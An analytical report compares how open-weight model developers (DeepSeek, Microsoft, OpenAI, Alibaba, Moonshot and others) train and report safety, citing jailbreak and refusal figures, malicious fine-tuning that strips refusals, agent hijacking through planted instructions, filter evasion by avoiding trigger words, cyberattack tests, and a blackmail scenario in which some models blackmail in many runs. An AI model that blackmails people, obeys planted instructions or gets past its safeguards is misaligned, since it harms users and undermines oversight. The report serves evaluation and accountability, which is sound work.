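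Part of the problem lies in R1's reasoning. In the same results, the bare model's score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of reasoning. So for roughly a quarter of the requests, R1 wrote harmful material while reasoning but gave an acceptable final answer. By this measure, the safety reward DeepSeek applied to R1's reasoning during training had limited success.

For its test of other languages, DeepSeek translated the in-house questions into 50 languages, in full for common languages and in part for rarer ones, which produced 9,330 questions. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. As a percentage of the maximum, a model's score is therefore

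$$\text{score} = \text{safe}\,\% + 0.8 \times \text{rejected}\,\%$$

R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with the filter, compared with 88.3% for Claude and 75.2% for GPT-4o. Applying the formula to only R1's Chinese and English results gives 73.7% alone and 86.0% with the filter, so R1 was on average about as safe in the other languages as in those two. Its lowest score was 66.8%, in Vietnamese. DeepSeek treats a score below 60% as high risk, and GPT-4o scored below 60% in Tibetan and Amharic.

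This consistency is a strength, because safety training in one language doesn't always carry over to others. But the scoring rule makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. A program that refused every question would score 80%, which is higher than R1, V3 or GPT-4o scored without DeepSeek's filter. The 60% line is also lenient, because a model that never refused could give unsafe answers to 40% of the questions and still stay out of the high-risk group.

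### What happened under jailbreaks

R1's worst results came from jailbreaks. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, attached them at random to its in-house questions, and had GPT-4o judge the replies, prompting it to look for manipulation.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, plain question | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
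| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the disguised questions and refused only 1.9%. Moonshot found the same weakness with its iterative jailbreak. DeepSeek doesn't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3. If the judge saw R1's chain of reasoning, that could account for part of the gap, since hiding the reasoning made a large difference on HarmBench.

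Adding the filter cut R1's unsafe rate to 4.3%, lower than that of any outside model, but raised its refusal rate to 87.3%. About 8% of questions therefore got a safe and useful answer. Most hosts would probably accept this for questions that contain a jailbreak. The same filter worked better with V3, which gave fewer unsafe answers (2.3%) and safely answered about half the questions. A filter can make up for poor safety training, but only by refusing far more often.

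Oddly, with the filter on, both models were safer under jailbreaks than on plain questions. The keyword list may explain this, because jailbreak templates are long and full of suspicious language and so probably trigger the keyword check more often than short, plainly worded questions do. If so, the filter is weakest against harmful questions asked in everyday words.

DeepSeek concludes that jailbreaks made every model it tested more likely both to give unsafe answers and to refuse, but three rows of its results contradict this. R1 without its filter refused less often, and both filtered models gave fewer unsafe answers. The supplement also groups o1 with R1 as a reasoning model that relies heavily on its filter. DeepSeek could measure R1's reliance by turning the filter off, but it saw only o1's replies, and OpenAI may have trained o1's refusals into its weights. The o1 results therefore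 can't settle whether a reasoning model can be safe without a filter.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the R1 study, describes the safety tests as thorough but static. In the jailbreak test, for example, DeepSeek paired questions at random with a fixed set of templates. A determined attacker would rewrite the prompt after each refusal, as Moonshot's attacking model did, so the 4.3% figure is probably optimistic. A person who worked out which words trigger the filter could also avoid them.

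### What the safety report leaves out

All of the published results concern content safety, even those for the 40 questions on cybercrime and the 40 on threats to national security. The safety section contains no frontier-risk evaluations, although tech360.tv reports that DeepSeek had already run some.

DeepSeek doesn't estimate how easily someone could train R1 to stop refusing, either. For an open-weight model, this is at least as important as jailbreaks, because further training removes refusals permanently, while a jailbreak has to work each time. Few attackers would probably bother with training, though, since R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of questions disguised with templates that anyone can paste in.

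The report also omits the models that most individuals can run. Together with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning, so they missed the stage that included R1's safety reward. They may have picked up some caution from the examples or kept some from the original models, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing refusals. DeepSeek tested all six on mathematics, science and code, but the supplement's safety results include none of them. The results also omit R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any safety reward.

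These gaps fit the view that DeepSeek wrote the safety report to accompany a scientific paper about R1. A report for people deciding what to download would have covered the whole release. The report is most useful to companies that host R1, because it describes how weak the model is against jailbreaks without a filter, describes a filter that helps, and includes most of what they need to copy that filter.

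### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek released V3.1, V3.2 and V4 without journal peer review, so no referee could ask for safety tests before its reports on them came out. People studying the company continued to use the R1 supplement. For example, the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes it on the data behind DeepSeek-V3-Base.

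The supplement's safety results can't replace tests of the newer models, since even V3 and R1, which share a base model, differed by almost 50 percentage points in their rates of unsafe responses under jailbreaks. V4 could be much safer than R1 or no safer at all, so a company that plans to run it needs results for V4.

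## How far apart are the two American developers, Microsoft and OpenAI?

Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning in April 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. Both companies trained their models to refuse harmful requests, so they differ mostly in what they tested and published. Microsoft summarized its main safety test in one sentence without giving a figure. OpenAI published tables of scores and a separate paper on how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

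### How Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for safety

Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as R1. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning an earlier chat model, Phi-4, on more than 1.4 million questions with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). The questions covered science, mathematics, coding and safety. For the safety questions, Microsoft gave o3-mini detailed guidelines on how to answer, then removed the guidelines before training, so Phi-4-reasoning had to learn the rules from the questions and answers alone. Microsoft doesn't report how many safety questions it used, whereas DeepSeek did for R1.

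As a side effect of this method, Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its chain of reasoning, although its prompts never included them. Microsoft also trained it not to reveal the guidelines or the reasoning in its final answer. This keeps the guidelines private on a service that hides the reasoning, but anyone who runs the model themselves can read them in its reasoning.

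Safety also influenced Microsoft's choice of starting model. The team tried fine-tuning two versions of Phi-4, one from before its ordinary chat and safety training and one from after. Both reasoned about equally well, but the later version was slightly safer, so Microsoft used it. The team made most other decisions based on reasoning scores. It compared training recipes on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and added the safety data only in the last of the twelve experiments charted in its report.

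Microsoft then made a second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, through reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems. The reward depended on correctness, length, formatting and repetition. Microsoft kept the version with the best AIME 2024 score, which came after 90 steps. DeepSeek also trained R1 heavily on mathematics, but followed that with a stage that included a safety reward. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had no such stage, so if the mathematics training weakened its refusals, no later training restored them.

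### The "minor regression"

In Microsoft's main safety test, one language model played a user talking with Phi-4-reasoning, and another checked the replies for successful jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of intellectual property. Abdin and colleagues report a "minor regression" from Phi-4 but give no numbers, so a company choosing between the two models can't tell how much worse Phi-4-reasoning did. Microsoft reports no such result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the model whose last round of training had nothing to do with safety.

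Microsoft was far more careful with mathematics. It ran AIME 2025 fifty times, gave standard deviations, and warned that comparing models on a single run can mislead, so the team knew how to report a noisy result.

It does give figures for Toxigen, a collection of toxic and neutral statements about 13 groups of people, which the model has to label as toxic or neutral. Phi-4 correctly labelled 72.6% of the toxic statements and 90.0% of the neutral ones. Phi-4-reasoning scored 86.7% and 84.7%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 77.3% and 90.5%. Averaging each model's two scores gives 81.3%, 85.7% and 83.9%, so both reasoning models improved on Phi-4. Still, the mathematics training removed much of the gain on toxic statements in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Toxigen in this form measures whether a model can recognise hate speech, which is useful for a content filter, but a model could do well on it and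 still write hate speech on request.

Abdin and colleagues warn that automated judges, which they used themselves, struggle with long chains of reasoning because a reasoning model restates the problem and tries out hypothetical cases. A judge may mistake one of these for a harmful statement, or lose track and miss a real one. The warning applies equally to DeepSeek, which used GPT-4o to judge R1. This problem may be one reason Microsoft left out the figures, though the company doesn't say so.

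Microsoft had covered safety more fully in its December 2024 report on Phi-4, so the thin section of April 2025 wasn't simply the company's habit. In March 2026 it released a 15-billion-parameter model that also handles images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) lists four public safety datasets used in the last of three training stages. They cover hateful images, harmful requests and adversarial prompts, among other things. The report also shows that, in automated safety testing, the model broke the safety policy in 1.4% of text tests and 4.5% of tests with images.

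The 2025 report has no numbers like these, but they are hard to use because Aneja and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or a result for any other model. They also tested for jailbreaks and copyright violations but published no separate score for either. The higher rate for images is still a useful warning that anyone building an app that accepts photographs should expect about three times as many bad replies as the text figure suggests. Neither report's safety section includes a frontier-risk evaluation.

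### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss, and how well it refuses

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety work at two points in training.

In the first stage of training, when the models learned from general text, OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff. The halving seems to have made little difference, since o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the reduction, did about as well on biology tests after similar further training.

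Later, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Microsoft's method looks broadly similar. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to prioritize some instructions over others, so that a company hosting the model can set rules its users can't override.

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of reasoning. If a developer penalises signs of misbehaviour there, a model can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway, which makes the chain useless for catching it. But the reasoning can contain text that breaks OpenAI's own safety rules, and OpenAI tells companies not to show it to their users unfiltered. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied its safety reward to R1's reasoning too. OpenAI's choice leaves more harmful text visible to someone running the weights at home.

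The table below gives some of OpenAI's content-safety results. Each figure is the share of tests that the model handled safely. For the refusal test, the first row averages OpenAI's eleven categories with equal weight.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder refusal test, average | 88% | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Harder refusal test, non-violent crime | 69% | 66% | 66% | 57% |
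| Known jailbreaks, worst of four categories | 98% | 96% | 97% | not given |
| Keeping the host's rule against a user's trick | 78% | 64% | 92% | not given |

OpenAI also ran an older, easier refusal test, on which gpt-oss-120b scored at least 96.7% in every category. The company plans to stop publishing these scores because its recent models all score near the top. On the harder test, which uses long conversations that resemble real use, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe replies in about three in ten conversations about non-violent crime. Moonshot found a similar gap between plain and disguised requests. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both results.

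OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, offers developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The refusal and jailbreak figures support this, but the last row of the table doesn't. OpenAI admits in the model card that gpt-oss generally did worse than o4-mini at following a host's rules, for reasons it hasn't worked out. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because other companies host it, and written instructions are the easiest safeguard for them to use.

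The jailbreak test is also limited because it uses known attacks. DeepSeek tested R1 with different prompts and a different judge, so readers can't compare its jailbreak results directly with these. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own models on refusals and jailbreaks, whereas Moonshot tested its rivals' models on the same questions as its own.

None of these scores includes a hosted filter. OpenAI notes that companies may need to add safeguards to match the protection on its own service, which is why it called its document a "model card" rather than a "system card".

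### Malicious fine-tuning

Refusal scores measure a model as its developer released it, but an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model before using it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, then tested what they could do. It calls this malicious fine-tuning, and it did not release the retrained versions.

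The imagined attacker has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusal rates to nearly zero. Wallace and colleagues found that the model could keep its general abilities after this training. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the weights would therefore not stop such an attacker. They do more to deter people without the means or patience to retrain a model, and to protect ordinary users. OpenAI then tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity.

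OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for tracking dangerous abilities. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, or a model's ability to do AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the malicious fine-tuning because it thought the model was too far below the threshold for a little more training to matter.

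OpenAI used its closed model o3 for comparison. It had already judged o3 to be below High, so a retrained gpt-oss that scored lower was presumably below High too. The next table summarises the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and open models | Retrained gpt-oss and human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | gpt-oss one point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers |
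| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | o3 better | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 | Below the median expert |
| Long questions about biological threats | o3 better | No clear difference | Above the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | o3 better | Clearly better than all three | Below the top fifth of experts |

The open models were Kimi K2, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), and Qwen3 Thinking (a version of Qwen3 that always reasons). Judging by these tests, retrained gpt-oss contained a good deal of information about biological threats but was poor at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. A novice would need help with such failures, so OpenAI reasonably concluded that the model stayed below High.

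The paper's abstract places retrained gpt-oss below o3, which is true of OpenAI's internal tests taken together. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. "Close to o3" would describe the results of all the tests.

The retraining achieved little in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement on the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five practice networks where a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack, and every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so the retraining had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on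 slow commands or giving up too early. The zero scores date from August 2025, and by November 2026 Moonshot was removing cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit its ability in that area.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which a real attacker might do better than they did. Their specialist data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't try putting back the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. Their test therefore approximates the worst case, which could be more severe than what they measured. Even so, the test was much more demanding than anything in the Phi, Qwen, Kimi or R1 reports.

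### What METR accepted and questioned

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft, details of the training data, and test results from a retrained o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

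The changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, to make its imagined attacker stronger in the model's weakest area. It built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers. It also replaced an outdated virology test and separated refusals from wrong answers, since refusals can hide a model's ability.

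OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons. One reviewer wanted it to give the model several attempts in every test and count the best one. OpenAI had tried something similar in some tests and expected little from extending it to all of them. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk threshold because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that ProtocolQA measured something the other tests missed. The third recommendation was a way of comparing refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would add little information.

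METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. It counts five of those six as done and one as partly done. The partly done one was to set clear criteria for placing a model in the High class, and OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it didn't share them. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used at the time, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model is classed as High could therefore depend heavily on how much weight OpenAI gives that one test, and outsiders can't check that weight.

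METR's approval is also limited in scope. OpenAI limited the review to proposals it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review did not cover groups better funded than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for honest purposes and publishes the result, which others then build on. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

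*Nature*'s referees reviewed DeepSeek's R1 only after its release. METR and the others advised OpenAI before it released gpt-oss, when they could still change the tests and, at least in principle, the decision to release the model.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on the model staying below High and on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what already available models allow. Another open model adds little risk if attackers can already get equally good help from an existing one. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company can't do much about an open model after releasing it.

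Whether gpt-oss advanced what open models could do depended on what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had already released. When OpenAI began its work, its main comparison was R1-0528, and SecureBio found that retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, so OpenAI added them and found them good enough at biology that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. If Alibaba and Moonshot had released their models a few months later, OpenAI would have found it harder to justify releasing the same model. It might still have gone ahead, since its finding on the High threshold would not have changed.

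OpenAI based its decision on tests it had to run on other companies' models. In effect, it published biology results for rival models whose technical reports give none in their main text.

The model card makes the claim in a weak form, that on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near the released gpt-oss, and in a strong form, that existing open models came close even to the retrained gpt-oss. The weak form has better support, because Wallace and colleagues found that their retrained model was generally the most capable open model, and both versions of gpt-oss clearly beat the other models on TroubleshootingBench. The researchers concede that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

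The comparison probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to its rivals, because OpenAI retrained its own model and gave it a web browser but tested the rivals largely as they came. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, narrowing the gap. On the other hand, the scores have margins of error of several points and leave out practical differences, such as how easy a model is to run or retrain. A model that fits on one graphics card could be more useful to an attacker than a slightly better one that needs many.

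The more serious objection is that small increases in risk add up when every developer reasons this way. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks real danger, that the best open model scores 40, and that each new release scores 3 points above the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the seventh release passes 60. Wallace and colleagues make this objection themselves, and recommend that developers also look at absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by checking it against the High threshold. A developer with no threshold of its own can only compare its model with rivals' models, and that comparison will nearly always favour release once a rival has released first.

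### OpenAI's next open release

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight reasoning models that it made by training gpt-oss further. They read a policy and label text according to it, so a company can use them to build its own filter. They serve much the same purpose as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, except that the user supplies the rules.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) provides basic safety evaluations with the original gpt-oss as the baseline, so OpenAI continued to publish safety results with its weights. The report's summary mentions no new round of malicious fine-tuning. The case for one was weaker this time because an attacker could already start from gpt-oss, and training a model to label text is unlikely to teach it much biology. A larger and more capable open model would better test whether OpenAI still considers the full procedure worth doing.

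Microsoft also maintained its safety practices and improved them somewhat. Like the 2025 Phi model, the 2026 model had safety data in its training and an automated content-safety test, but this time Microsoft published figures.

### Why the two companies differ

Both companies are American and sell to customers in Europe, so differences in law probably explain little of the gap between them, except where a legal duty depends on a model's size.

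Size is a good reason for Microsoft to skip frontier-risk evaluations, because small models know fewer facts. On SimpleQA, a factual quiz, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8%. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful abilities depend on knowledge more than on reasoning, and OpenAI retrained only its larger model. Microsoft could reasonably have assumed that a 14-billion-parameter model would not help someone plan a poisoning. But it did not test that assumption, and it advertised Phi-4-reasoning as approaching the full R1 on reasoning tasks.

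Size can't explain the missing content-safety figures. OpenAI published refusal and jailbreak scores for gpt-oss-20b, which isn't much larger than Phi-4-reasoning.

OpenAI's closed models probably mattered more for the tools they left it to reuse than for the reputation it had to protect. The data filters came from GPT-4o and many of the tests from o3. OpenAI had also already made non-refusing versions of other models, including the one behind its ChatGPT agent. Reputation can't be what separates the two companies, because Microsoft has an even larger business to protect if its open model causes harm.

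Each company mostly tested for the dangers that its own rules already named. OpenAI's existing safety framework looks like the best explanation for its frontier-risk work. The company had publicly committed to tracking certain dangers, had an internal advisory group to review the results, and would have had to explain exempting an open model from the tests it ran on its closed models. The Phi safety sections refer to Microsoft's Responsible AI principles, and the tests match them, covering hateful and violent content, jailbreaks and intellectual property.

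The two releases also had different purposes. The Phi researchers wanted to show how capable a small model can become with well-chosen data, and their reports are mainly about that. OpenAI was reversing a policy. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator thezvi, a critic, writes that the company had long considered releasing weights irresponsible and had now "caved under various pressures". A company reversing such a policy has good reason to document its safety work. The Phi team had no reversal to defend, but it already had the scores behind its "minor regression" and could have published them in one more table.

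## Does a thin safety report mean light safety training?

The table compares the five developers' main reports. Each entry dates from the report in the first column unless it carries its own date. "Outside review" covers only reviews the developer took part in, not tests other people ran later.

| Developer and report | Safety training described | Content-safety tests | Frontier-risk evaluation | Outside review | Hosted filter |
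|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3, May 2025 | No refusal training; safety labels on the training text | None in the main text | None in the main text | None described | None described; separate Qwen3Guard filter, October 2025 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2, July 2025 | Practice against jailbreaks, no quantities | Four models, 47 kinds of request, five ways of asking | None in the main text | None described | None described |
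| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | 106,000 safety prompts, last 400 training steps (September 2025) | In-house questions, jailbreaks, six public benchmarks, 50 languages (September 2025) | None in the safety section (September 2025) | *Nature*'s referees, after release (September 2025) | Described in detail (September 2025) |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-reasoning, April 2025 | Safety questions answered under guidelines, number not given | "Minor regression" without figures; Toxigen scores | None in the safety section | None described | None described |
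| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Filtered training text, deliberative alignment | Refusals, jailbreaks, keeping a host's rules | Biology and cybersecurity, after malicious fine-tuning | SecureBio, Daniel Kang and METR, before release | Mentioned without details |

Moonshot's own test of four models suggested that developers don't report safety training in proportion to how much they do. Qwen3 had the best overall results, and DeepSeek's two models had the worst. If reporting matched training, Qwen models would be the easiest to get to comply with harmful requests, and R1 would be harder than Kimi K2. Outside testers have since examined newer models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

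### DeepSeek's models in outside tests

DeepSeek eventually published far more about R1's safety than Alibaba or Moonshot published about their 2025 models. Outsiders still found DeepSeek's models easy to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1 alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

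CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally, so DeepSeek's hosted filter did not affect the results. As in DeepSeek's own tests, some of the closed models' lead may come from their filters. The American group included gpt-oss, an open model, but CAISI's announcement gives only a combined figure for the group.

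CAISI also had a political mandate. The Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". But CAISI's jailbreak figure is close to the 86% that DeepSeek itself had reported two weeks earlier for R1 without the filter, so the politics are not a good reason to dismiss that result.

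CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation, of V4-Pro in April 2026, covered ability and cost but not safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards in May. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4-Pro harmful requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4-Pro refused every direct request, but low-skill attacks got past its refusals at least 98% of the time. One of these attacks was an unmodified jailbreak that was already public for the earlier V3.2.

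V4-Pro's perfect score on direct requests means that it had learned to refuse, most likely because DeepSeek trained it to. The old jailbreak is better evidence of DeepSeek's effort than the 98%, because DeepSeek didn't have to discover it. DeepSeek could have added the jailbreak to V4's training, much as Moonshot had K2 practise against machine-written ones. If the jailbreak appeared too late for that, DeepSeek could still have blocked it on its own service, where FAR.AI ran the test, so either it didn't try or its fix failed.

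### Moonshot's K3

Outsiders have also evaluated Moonshot's later models. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, and K3 has had a government assessment and a private audit.

UK AISI and CAISI published the government assessment in July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and before the weights were due. It focused on cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent security holes in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 holes.

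The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and nothing penalised the model for setting off alarms, so this result applies at most to small and badly protected companies.

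UK AISI and CAISI add that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the service-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure ability, so the scores can't be used to compare how often the models refuse. K3's willingness also doesn't prove that Moonshot did too little safety training. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests either, and security staff ask for the same kind of help as attackers.

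How much cybersecurity work a model refuses depends a good deal on whom its developer wants to serve. *CyberDualEval* (2026) includes 430 requests for proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a security hole is real. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of them, while the company's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones. This gap does not show that OpenAI took less care over Terra's safety.

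*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is a private audit by one person and hasn't been peer reviewed, but it separates the weights from the hosted filter, which few tests do. Agarwal gave K3 the same harmless and unsafe prompts in two setups. Through Moonshot's service, with reasoning on, K3 refused or returned nothing for 98% of the unsafe prompts and 70% of the harmless ones. When Agarwal ran the released weights through another company, with reasoning off and no filter, K3 refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 4% of the harmless ones.

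The exact percentages deserve little weight because the two set-ups differ in reasoning as well as filtering, and an appendix lists other figures for the same test, including 44% for unsafe prompts, without reconciling them. But these problems can't easily explain such a large contrast on harmless prompts. Moonshot's service also returned empty replies to many of those prompts, so it evidently runs a blunt filter, which the K2 report doesn't describe. The refusals from the bare weights suggest that Moonshot also trained K3 to refuse.

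Agarwal also tested whether models would blackmail somebody when given the opportunity. K3 did so in 4% of 100 runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% of runs on the bare weights, depending on the scoring method. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Refusal tests miss this kind of difference because nobody in the scenario makes a harmful request.

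### Safety work that developers didn't report

The Korean operator SK Telecom, which is outside the five, provides the best counterexample to the idea that thin reports mean light training. It released A.X K2, an open-weight model with 688 billion parameters, and described its safety training at some length. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that about 83,000 of the 9 million fine-tuning examples concerned safety. Each came from a written safety specification matched to the subject and type of request. Later stages of reinforcement learning added adversarial prompts and used a judge model that rewarded safe, useful answers and penalised harmful ones.

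SK Telecom then tested its model against the model's predecessor and two rivals, using 224 adversarial Korean prompts written by its own staff. Of these, 78% are conversations that build up to the harmful request over several messages. GPT-5 judged the answers. The figures below are attack success rates, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, so lower is safer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
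|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom, previous model) | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 66.1% | 40.6% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 did best. It led A.X K2 by 13 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. The result is more convincing because SK Telecom wrote the prompts, chose the judge and had good reason to prefer its own model, A.X K2. That model did best with reasoning off, so its safety training clearly had some effect, but much of the benefit disappeared with reasoning on, while Qwen3.5's results hardly changed.

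Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes no refusal training, but Qwen3.5, a later model in the same family, withstood nearly four in five of these attacks. Alibaba may have changed its methods in between. But Qwen3 also did well in Moonshot's test, and two generations of models seem unlikely to have learned to resist manipulation as a side effect of something else. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba does a fair amount of safety training but doesn't write much about it.

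Z.ai is a similar case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records that the company published none of its own results on safeguards, resistance to hijacking or cyber ability. CAISI put 30 malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though still much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any added filter but left the American companies' filters on, so the gap between countries reflects both training and filtering. That difference in filtering doesn't affect the comparison among the Chinese models, where GLM-5.2 did best even though Z.ai had published no safeguard results. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a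 working attack, so its refusals seem to depend on the request sounding malicious.

DeepSeek may have left safety tests, as well as safety training, out of its reports. On 16 September 2025, the day before *Nature* published the R1 paper, a person familiar with the matter said that DeepSeek had internally evaluated its models for frontier risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the findings of such evaluations.

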